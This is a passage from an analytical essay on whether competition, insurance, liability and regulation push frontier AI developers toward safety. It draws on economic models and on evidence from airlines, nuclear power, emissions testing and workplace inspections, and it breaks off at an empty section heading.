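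For companies that adopted safety frameworks later, the Seoul commitments are a better explanation than competition. Meta could have followed Anthropic's example at any time, as OpenAI had done, but it published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, in the month of the Paris summit, the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month too. A shared deadline explains this timing better than competitive pressure, which doesn't normally affect three companies in the same month.

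The deadline didn't get every company to comply. Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to 20, and at least eight of the 20, including Mistral, were missing from METR's list in December 2025. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that ignored them risked only embarrassment.

Governments also depended on the companies that had gone first, because without working examples it would have been harder to get 16 companies to accept safety frameworks at Seoul. Anthropic, with METR's help, seems to have supplied the model, while governments set a date and persuaded more companies to adopt it. Dubach suggests that even the early frameworks could be similar because large laboratories were reacting to the same regulatory pressure. The sequence of dates can't rule this out.

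METR's comparison also shows which parts of the frameworks spread most easily. All 12 frameworks have measures to prevent misuse of released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine describe conditions for stopping a release, and eight describe conditions for stopping development. Only seven commit to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities, and without such tests a developer could underestimate the danger. The parts that could keep a company from releasing a product were therefore less common. But the late adopters Meta and Microsoft included all nine elements that METR looked for, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

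Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the race, saying they stalled meaningful regulation for years. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Nobody can test this, but it is a fair challenge to a strategy that counted on good examples becoming law.

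### Do customers and staff reward safety?

Competition to be safer lasts longer if companies profit from it. Business customers seem to value Anthropic's emphasis on safety, but that is mostly evidence that they want dependable products. By contrast, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about limits on use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which protect people other than the customer.

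Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the Defense Department responded to Anthropic's refusal by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". That label could also deter companies that do business with the military from working with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

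A very large customer punished a developer for restricting how its AI could be used, and a competitor took the business almost immediately. Atlas Daily concludes that if one company refuses on ethical grounds, another will step in. It also claims that OpenAI's deal left room for surveillance of American citizens, but its summary of the contract is second-hand and therefore weak evidence of what the contract allows.

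Consumers reacted in the opposite way. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. Downloading an app costs people almost nothing, and the dispute gave Anthropic enormous publicity, so this may not show a lasting willingness to pay. But the dispute evidently didn't ruin the company. A developer with many customers can afford to refuse one of them, even a powerful one, but a startup that depended on a defence contract would find that much harder.

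The evidence from recruitment is thinner. Amodei gives no figures for his claim that recruits help to spread good safety practices. People also leave companies over safety. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI and called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". We can't tell from his departure whether OpenAI found it hard to replace him or spent more on safety as a result.

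Staff moving between companies might increase the differences between developers. If the researchers who worry most about safety all move to the most careful company, that company benefits, but fewer people remain elsewhere to object to a risky release. Competition for staff improves safety across the industry only if other companies change their practices to keep these researchers, instead of hiring replacements who worry less.

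### Why companies fix common failures and neglect rare catastrophes

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reasons to demand safety. It can inspect the developer, charge more if the developer takes risks, or refuse coverage until the developer improves. But insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage (moral hazard). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when the insurer's pressure for safety outweighs moral hazard. Trout has an interest in the answer because he works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

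Trout distinguishes between product accidents, which harm a company's customers, and non-product accidents, which harm other people. He finds that insurers can add relatively little for product accidents and small risks, because customers and courts already give companies good reasons to be careful. Insurers could be most useful for catastrophic non-product accidents, where market pressure to be careful is weakest.

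Experience partly explains the difference. Suppose a developer's model causes 1,000 small failures a year, each costing customers $100,000. The model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs strangers $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year in both cases. Over ten years, the developer will see about 10,000 small failures, hear complaints about them and learn which fixes work, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the disaster won't happen in that time.

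Buyers also have difficulty telling which developer is safer, and they can't reward the safer one if they can't identify it. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The second is ten times safer, but both will almost certainly have a clean record after ten years, with probabilities of 99 and 99.9 per cent.

Psychological biases make this neglect worse. People tend to underestimate dangers they can't easily remember happening, and Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-funded startups. A founder who has released several models without a disaster may credit their own good judgment, although a careless founder would probably have had the same record.

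Another problem is that competitors can use many of the results of safety research without paying for them, which gives each developer a reason to wait for another to do the work.

Developers also share a reputation. Trout compares the danger to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A similar accident with AI would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part of the loss. Klein and Leffler argue that when buyers of ordinary products can't tell which company made a bad one, they punish all the sellers, and quality falls.

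Insurers may not fill this gap on their own. Their policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, where Trout thinks insurance would be most valuable. They also compete with each other, and in other industries some have underpriced risk to win customers. If insurers did this in AI, the race between developers would carry over into the insurance market. Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, to cover their catastrophic risks. He doubts that one will emerge unless the law requires developers to buy such cover.

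## What can regulation add, and when does it backfire?

Customers and insurers give a developer little reason to prevent rare disasters that harm strangers. A government can give it a stronger reason by making it pay after it causes harm (liability) or by setting safety requirements beforehand (regulation). Either can work in theory, but a badly placed rule can leave products less safe than no rule. The laws on frontier AI are too new to have produced much evidence.

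### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

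A developer knows its own models better than any official does, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. If the developer has to pay for the harm it causes, it can work out which safeguards are worth the expense. But a government may know things that the developer doesn't, such as classified information about likely attackers or incidents at competing companies. Liability may also discourage developers from learning about risks, since a worrying test result could later help a victim win in court. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and finds this especially concerning because society relies on developers to discover the dangers.

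At least for catastrophes, regulation has an advantage over liability because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little (the judgment-proof problem). Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. A safety requirement avoids both problems because it applies before the harm, when the company still has something to lose.

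Developers may also escape being sued, because investigators can't always trace an attack to the model that helped the attacker. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the usual remedy of raising damages. If victims succeed in only one case in four, courts should award four times the harm, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm it causes. This works for moderate losses but not for a catastrophe, because the company already couldn't pay damages equal to the harm.

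Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors have to check companies that may never cause an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes this argument for negligence, the rule that holds a company responsible if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, though, with administrative costs that some estimates put at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Administrative cost is probably the least important consideration for frontier AI, because there are only a dozen or so developers to inspect.

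Liability therefore seems better suited to everyday failures of AI systems, and regulation to catastrophes. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives liability a larger role because it "directly addresses the core policy problem". He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argued in Lawfare that liability is useful but that regulation is probably the better tool if a government has to choose. The best argument for Weil's view is that a company facing the full cost of harm has a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator has thought of, but no frontier developer faces the full cost of a catastrophe.

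Courts could strengthen liability for smaller harms by bringing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability into negligence law, as Ramakrishnan suggests. The doctrine lets a victim prove a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the design mistake behind it. That would help people harmed by AI models, because even the developers often can't explain why a model failed.

### Using both together

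A government doesn't have to choose one or the other. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the two mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which gives it a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. Society wants it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under liability, a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued instead minimises

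*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

so it takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

Two hypothetical developers each have an accident probability of 1/*x*, where *x* is the developer's safety spending in millions of dollars. An accident would cause $100 million of harm at one and $10 billion at the other. Both could pay full damages, but victims win only one case in four.

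| Rule | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Average cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Liability alone | $5 million | $50 million | $137.5 million |
| Best single standard | $71 million | $71 million | $142 million |
| Liability and a $10 million standard | $10 million | $50 million | $135 million |

Combining a safety standard with liability costs least because the standard corrects the low-risk developer's spending, while liability pushes the high-risk developer to spend well above the standard. With liability in place, the regulator can also set a much lower standard ($10 million instead of $71 million).

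The result depends on how much the companies own. If each had assets of only $400 million, liability alone would lead the high-risk developer to spend $10 million, and the average cost would rise to $517.5 million. The $71 million standard would then be the best policy, and adding liability would not improve it. Every developer is in roughly this position for the worst risks from AI, because the damages could exceed its assets.

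### Standards, liability, disclosure and licensing

The $10 million safeguard in the first section left the developer $6 million worse off, because most of the harm it prevented would have fallen on strangers. Each of the main legal tools could change the developer's decision about whether to adopt it in a different way.

A minimum standard makes the developer install the safeguard or risk a fine. To deter violations, the expected fine has to exceed $6 million, so if inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine itself has to exceed $12 million. A standard gives the developer no reason to do more than it requires.

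Liability makes the developer bear enough of the harm that the safeguard is worth its cost, and gives the developer a reason to look for further improvements.

Disclosure doesn't change the cost of the safeguard or the developer's legal bill, so it works only if customers, staff, investors or insurers respond to the information. Their response would have to cost a developer without the safeguard more than $6 million. That is plausible for a fault that affects customers, but less so for a danger to strangers.

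Licensing bars a developer from training or releasing a model until an official approves it. If each day of delay costs $1 million in lost sales, the developer will install a required safeguard rather than lose $7 million by waiting a week. Losing a licence hurts even a company that is too poor to pay damages. If every developer needs approval, a cautious one is also less likely to lose customers to a rival that skipped safety tests. However, the regulator has to judge each model before it has a record, and established companies may try to influence who gets a licence.

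### Liability and standards in the toy racing model

In the toy racing model, *x* is the share of effort that a firm puts into speed, and also the chance of disaster if it wins. Suppose the law now makes the firm that caused the disaster pay a penalty *F*, in addition to the loss *L* that every firm suffers. With *V* still the value of a safe win, the expected payoff of firm *i* becomes

(*x_i*/*X*)[(1 − *x_i*)*V* − *x_iF*] − *L*(*x_1*² + … + *x_n*²)/*X*,

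and in equilibrium each firm chooses

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / [(2*n* − 1)(*V* + *F*) + *nL*].

The table applies this to five firms with *V* = *L* = 1.

| Rule | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | −0.14 |
| Penalty of 1, of which firms can pay only half | 21.6% | −0.08 |
| Penalty of 1, paid in full | 17.4% | −0.04 |
| Standard that caps *x* at 0.1 | 10% | 0.08 |

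A penalty as large as the prize makes a five-firm race safer than an unregulated race between two firms, where the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. The penalty also makes the race profitable for the firms instead of loss-making, even though one of them may have to pay it, because it slows down their rivals.

The standard does better here partly because a penalty of 1 is too small. Reducing the risk to 10 per cent would require a penalty *F* of 2.9 times the prize, and reducing it to 1 per cent would require 43 times the prize, which no company could pay.

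The standard's advantage also depends on enforcement. If four firms respect the cap, the fifth does best by secretly raising its speed to about 22 per cent. This raises its expected payoff from 8 to 13.4 per cent of the prize, and the chance of disaster from 10 to 14.1 per cent. To deter this, the expected fine has to exceed the firm's gain, which is 5.4 per cent of the prize. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the fine would have to exceed $5.4 billion if inspectors caught every cheat, or $10.8 billion if they caught half, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

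The regulator must also know what to measure and where to set the limit. A cap of 0.3 would change nothing, because the firms already choose 0.286. A real regulator can't observe a company's division between speed and safety directly, and may end up checking documents instead. We also can't use the toy model to show that 0.1 is the right limit. It leaves out the benefits people lose when useful AI arrives later, so a stricter cap always looks better.

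### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The government first announces minimum safety levels. The developer then invests in the AI's performance and safety, the specialist adds its own improvements, and the two share the revenue. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

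In their main example, the companies split revenue equally, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount. If the developer brings safety to *β₀* and the specialist then raises it to *β₁*, their payoffs from safety are

developer: ½*β₁* − *β₀*²

specialist: ½*β₁* − (*β₁* − *β₀*)².

Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5.

Suppose the government requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, when its level is already 0.5. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 before it can sell anything. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. By these formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing its usual share.

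| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and specialist 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

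The last two rules make both companies better off, even though they only restrict the companies' options. Without regulation, both would gain by promising to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise. The law solves this by binding both.

Laufer and colleagues found that regulation can still backfire when the two companies negotiate how to share the revenue. They also proved that there is always a weak rule on the specialist that backfires when costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

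That condition limits what the result implies about catastrophes. A rule backfires by reducing safety work that companies already do because it brings in revenue. If a safeguard brought in no revenue, companies in this model would not provide it, so a rule could not reduce it. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest for reliability that customers notice. It is smaller for safeguards that protect people who aren't customers, although developers do some of that work voluntarily and could cut it back.

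PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* points out that American states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as employment, healthcare and insurance. Such rules could backfire if they are weak. California's SB 53 instead applies to the developer, and in this model a weak rule of that kind would at worst have no effect.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

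Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also describes a provider and businesses that adapt its model, but in this setup a minimum safety requirement on the businesses never reduces total safety. A requirement below the level they would choose anyway changes nothing, while a higher one makes them invest more in safety and the provider invests at least as much as before.

The main reason is how the provider gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it receives a share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates a fee after doing its own safety work, and a business that still has a lot of safety work to do will pay less. Suppose the provider's work saves each of ten businesses $1 million in required safety spending. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it can collect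 an extra $5 million in fees, which it would lose by leaving the work undone.

The models also differ before any rule exists. Tsoy's businesses cut back when the provider does more, whereas Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer contributes, which leaves more for a badly placed rule to disrupt.

Which model fits better probably depends on the customer. A large bank can negotiate a lower price if it has to fix an AI system's problems itself. A small clinic that pays the list price can't, so the developer has more freedom to leave the fixes to the clinic.

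Some of Tsoy's results count against regulation. A very strict rule may lead businesses to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents increase safety work but reduce profits, which could slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. Subsidising the businesses works as long as they do some safety work of their own, but once they have stopped, the money has to go to the provider. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which real AI laws are unlikely to achieve.

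### What the laws have changed so far

The clearest change is in what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The other four companies in its index (Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) still had not published a full framework.

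SB 53 may explain part of this pattern, but most of the American companies had a framework before the law took effect in January 2026. The law more likely changed what the frameworks contain, though it hasn't always made them stricter. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, for example, was thin.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but this power depends on how clearly the developer wrote the framework. The law was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so the argument over whether the "ambiguous" wording of OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards also concerned OpenAI's legal duties.

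The European Commission has had stronger powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. Unlike the American fines, the European maximum grows with the company. An order to withdraw a model could cost a company even more, and it is effective even when the company can't afford a fine.

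These powers are only a few months old. Officials have to obtain documents, assess the model and hear the company's defence before they can punish anyone, so the number of fines to date would be a poor measure of the law's effect. The framework updates the institute recorded came before the powers began, so they were at most preparation for enforcement.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

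In the toy model, each firm is as tempted to cheat on a voluntary cap as on a legal cap that nobody enforces. The accord's best feature is therefore the auditor, which the Biden administration's voluntary commitments lacked. An auditor could tell a board that its company was breaking its promises, and if the results reached competitors, each developer would have less reason to fear that the others were cheating. But a company can choose a lenient auditor or ignore an unwelcome report without breaking the law.

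### Mistral's last place

Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 index despite the European Union's strict AI law, a result the institute called "European dissonance". This looks like a counterexample to the claim that regulation produces safety.

Mistral told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops AI. The objection has some merit because Mistral makes open-weight models, and the index gives credit for some safeguards that depend on controlling how a model is used. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and explain who is responsible for safety. The index's recommendations for Mistral include both of these steps, as well as improving its weak results on safety benchmarks. The three Chinese companies also release open models, and all scored higher than Mistral.

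Mistral's low score may partly reflect missing information. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. European law also requires less public disclosure than California's. CSIS lists keeping a safety framework among the European duties, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. Mistral could therefore have had internal policies that the experts never saw, although a company with good policies would have had strong reason to mention them when it came last.

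The comparison with American companies is also misleading, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the European Union, wherever it is based. Anthropic and OpenAI have to follow it too, so their higher scores can't show that companies do better without European regulation.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Mistral's score shows that the law, without active enforcement, had not led the company to publish a full framework, which is roughly what the toy model predicts. Later editions of the index will allow a better test. If enforcement works, Mistral should improve more than a company such as DeepSeek, which also makes open models but depends less on European customers.

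## What happened in other hazardous industries?

Other hazardous industries have faced competition and safety regulation for decades. Economists have used their records to compare airlines with different profits, nuclear plants with different owners, garages with different numbers of rivals, and workplaces that inspectors did or did not visit. Competition did clear harm only among the garages, whose customers wanted the rules broken.

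### Airlines

Until 1978, the US government restricted price competition between airlines. Rose recounts that economists had argued airlines competed on service instead. After the restrictions ended, passengers thought some aspects of service got worse, so it was reasonable to fear the same for safety, which is harder to see. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that "intense price competition" had harmed safety.

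Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested a narrower claim, that airlines with less money have more accidents. Her data covered 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Accidents cost money, so if she had used the same year's margin, low profits could have looked like the cause of a crash when they were its result. Her model was

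expected accidents = *D* × exp(*a* + *bM* + controls),

where *D* is the number of departures in thousands and *M* is the previous year's margin. The controls included the year, the average length of flights and whether the airline was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, which means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher would have 7.4 per cent fewer accidents (for example, 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42). This gain is modest, since accident rates across the industry were falling by about 7 per cent a year anyway. The estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That counts against the idea that profits and safety go together simply because some airlines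 have good managers.

The link between profits and accidents seems to depend on an airline's size. When each airline is compared with itself over time, the same rise in margin goes with 19 per cent fewer accidents at small airlines, 13 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones and 5 per cent fewer at large ones, though the last figure could easily be due to chance. Accidents are too rare to prove that the three groups differ, but Rose found a clear difference in reports of less serious incidents. She suggests that large airlines can draw on more money in a bad year, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, may watch them more closely.

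Rose found no clear difference in accident rates between small, medium-sized and large airlines that were breaking even. Size seems to have protected passengers when an airline had a bad financial year, without making flights safer in general. However, Rose had to leave out commuter airlines, so even the small airlines in her study were large for the industry.

Rose also found no increase in accident risk after 1978, when the government stopped controlling competition but the FAA still enforced its safety rules. Competition could still have done some harm that the data don't show. Her estimate implies that if competition had reduced margins by 3 percentage points, there would have been about 3 per cent more accidents, and the general improvement in safety would have hidden that increase within five months.

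The link between money and safety may also be more complicated than Rose's model allows. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. He found that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were less safe when they were close to a financial target and a small saving might let them reach it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending for this reason. If the same pattern holds for AI developers, one that narrowly misses its revenue forecast could be a greater concern than one in obvious trouble.

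### Nuclear power

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices the government controlled. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracted the change over the same period at those they kept, which removes any trend that affected all reactors equally.

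Safety seemed to improve at the reactors that entered the competitive market. Workers received less radiation, and the reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that indicated a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) attributes the result to the cost of an outage. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so they earn a large profit on each unit of electricity. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $20 to produce it, each day offline costs its owner 1,000 × 24 × $30 = $720,000, plus any repairs. A price-regulated utility could have borne less of this loss, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs. The new owners therefore had good reason to spend more on maintenance.

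Output rose too, which fits this explanation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found a 10 per cent gain in operating efficiency, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. But the sales also left the reactors with fewer owners, and the three largest companies ended up with more than a third of American nuclear capacity. An owner with many reactors can move good engineers and methods between them, so some of the improvement may have come from larger companies replacing smaller ones rather than from competition.

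The improvement in safety is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the data on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in method and data. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither side found that competition had made reactors less safe, so the conclusion that it did not reduce safety is better supported than the claim that it improved safety.

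Hausman does not think competition can replace regulation. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because the shutdown is how poor maintenance leads to lost sales. She adds that owners with limited liability have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs. She does not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

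Scrutiny before a reactor opened may also have helped. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other factors. The delays were not random, so some other difference between the reactors could explain this result. But if officials spent longer on the plants that worried them most, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of the reviews.

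### Vehicle emissions tests

New York requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether local competition made garages more lenient.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could compete by passing cars. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the following year, and a garage earns far more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost about $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross profit.

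Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so even the lower figure means that, for each additional competitor, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, so the average understates what happens when a garage loses a local monopoly.

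Busy areas might simply have better-maintained cars, or mechanics who learn from each other. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at several groups in which competition should matter more or less:

| Group | Effect of more competitors nearby |
|---|---|
| Garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's | No increase in leniency |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | No clear increase |
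| Cars from 2001 or later, whose tests are harder to manipulate | Almost no increase |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | Pass rate rises by about 0.25 percentage points per competitor |
| Garages open for a year or less | Pass rate rises several times as fast as at established garages |

The difference between older and newer cars is especially persuasive because competition affected pass rates where cheating was easier, which is hard to explain by better maintenance. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before a test, but this also resets several indicators that become ready again only after a good deal of driving. The rules let a car from 2000 pass with two indicators unready but a car from 2001 with only one, so this trick was easier on older cars.

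New York enforced its emissions-testing rules with nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. But auditors can't watch every test, and stricter limits may not help if garages can manipulate the results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

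### Workplace inspections

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often go where they expect trouble. They may visit a factory that has just had a serious accident, and that factory may still have more injuries the next year than a safe one they didn't visit. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can be "highly inaccurate" for this kind of reason.

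California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which allowed a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspections took place between 1996 and 2006 at single-location businesses in industries with high injury rates, such as woodworking and metalworking (Claims Journal, *Study*, 2012).

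In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspected businesses had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. If both estimates are right, the average cost of an injury fell by nearly a fifth, so the remaining injuries were probably less serious. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or made a business more likely to close.

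This is the strongest evidence of the four that an outside intervention caused an improvement, because inspectors visited randomly chosen workplaces. But it concerns a single inspection under laws that already applied to everyone, so it can't show the effect of introducing a new law. Injuries were also common enough for a few hundred workplaces to produce a clear result.

### Why competition had such different effects

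Passengers and electricity buyers gained nothing from lower safety, except perhaps a lower price. Car owners, however, had a lot to gain from a garage that was lenient about emissions, and the people who breathed the pollution had no say in which garage the owners chose. The table compares the industries on whether customers benefited from lower safety and on three other factors that could explain the results.

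| Case | Could customers judge the danger? | Did a safety failure cost revenue? | Was a regulator in place? | Did customers benefit from laxity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Hardly, except after a crash | Yes, through repairs, claims and lost passengers | Yes, before and after 1978 | Only through lower fares |
| Nuclear plants | Hardly | Yes, while the reactor was offline | Yes, with the power to close plants | Only through lower prices |
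| Emissions tests | They knew whether the car passed | No, strictness lost customers | Yes, but garages could hide cheating | Yes |
| Workplaces | Hardly, though workers often could | Partly, through compensation costs | Yes, with random inspections | Only through lower prices |
| Frontier AI | Often for everyday failures, rarely for catastrophic risks | Sometimes | Only recently, with limited powers | Sometimes |

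Competition can be compatible with safety even if customers don't judge the danger themselves. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important part of what they sell. Regulators, insurers and the cost of accidents can still keep a company careful.

Accidents affect revenue less in frontier AI than in nuclear power. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money immediately, whereas OpenAI could keep selling its existing models after the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal could give AI developers a similar incentive to prevent accidents, if they believe the Commission would use it.

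Nuclear plant owners also compete over different things than AI developers do. The reactors Hausman studied were already built, and an owner could not take customers from a rival by skipping an inspection. Her results therefore apply more to how carefully a developer will run a model it already sells than to whether it will rush to finish the next one. If a developer can win customers by testing for two weeks instead of two months, competition may reward cutting safety work, which cost reactor owners money.

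The emissions tests are a worrying comparison for safeguards that protect strangers. Some AI customers want a model that refuses fewer requests, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. But few want help making a pathogen, whereas nearly every car owner wants to pass the test. AI developers can also compete on price and quality much more than the garages could. The pressure to loosen safeguards is therefore likely to be strongest for those that get in the way of ordinary work, such as limits on cybersecurity tasks.

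The garages are more like AI auditors, such as those that Illinois will require, than like AI developers. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. This pressure would be strongest on new audit firms with few clients, as it was on new garages. Garages that tested only their owner's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby, which suggests that the problem is the customer's freedom to choose. A regulator could remove that freedom by assigning auditors to developers.

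Random inspections would probably work best for parts of AI safety that an outsider can check, such as who has access to model weights or whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Unannounced visits would supplement the companies' own assessments, but they couldn't easily establish whether the tests were good enough.

Rose's results on airlines suggest that regulators should pay particular attention to smaller AI developers whose finances are getting worse. Large developers with heavy financial commitments, such as Anthropic's computing contracts, may need attention too. Large airlines may have stayed safe in bad financial years partly because of the FAA, and AI developers have no comparable inspector.

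### Where the comparison with AI fails

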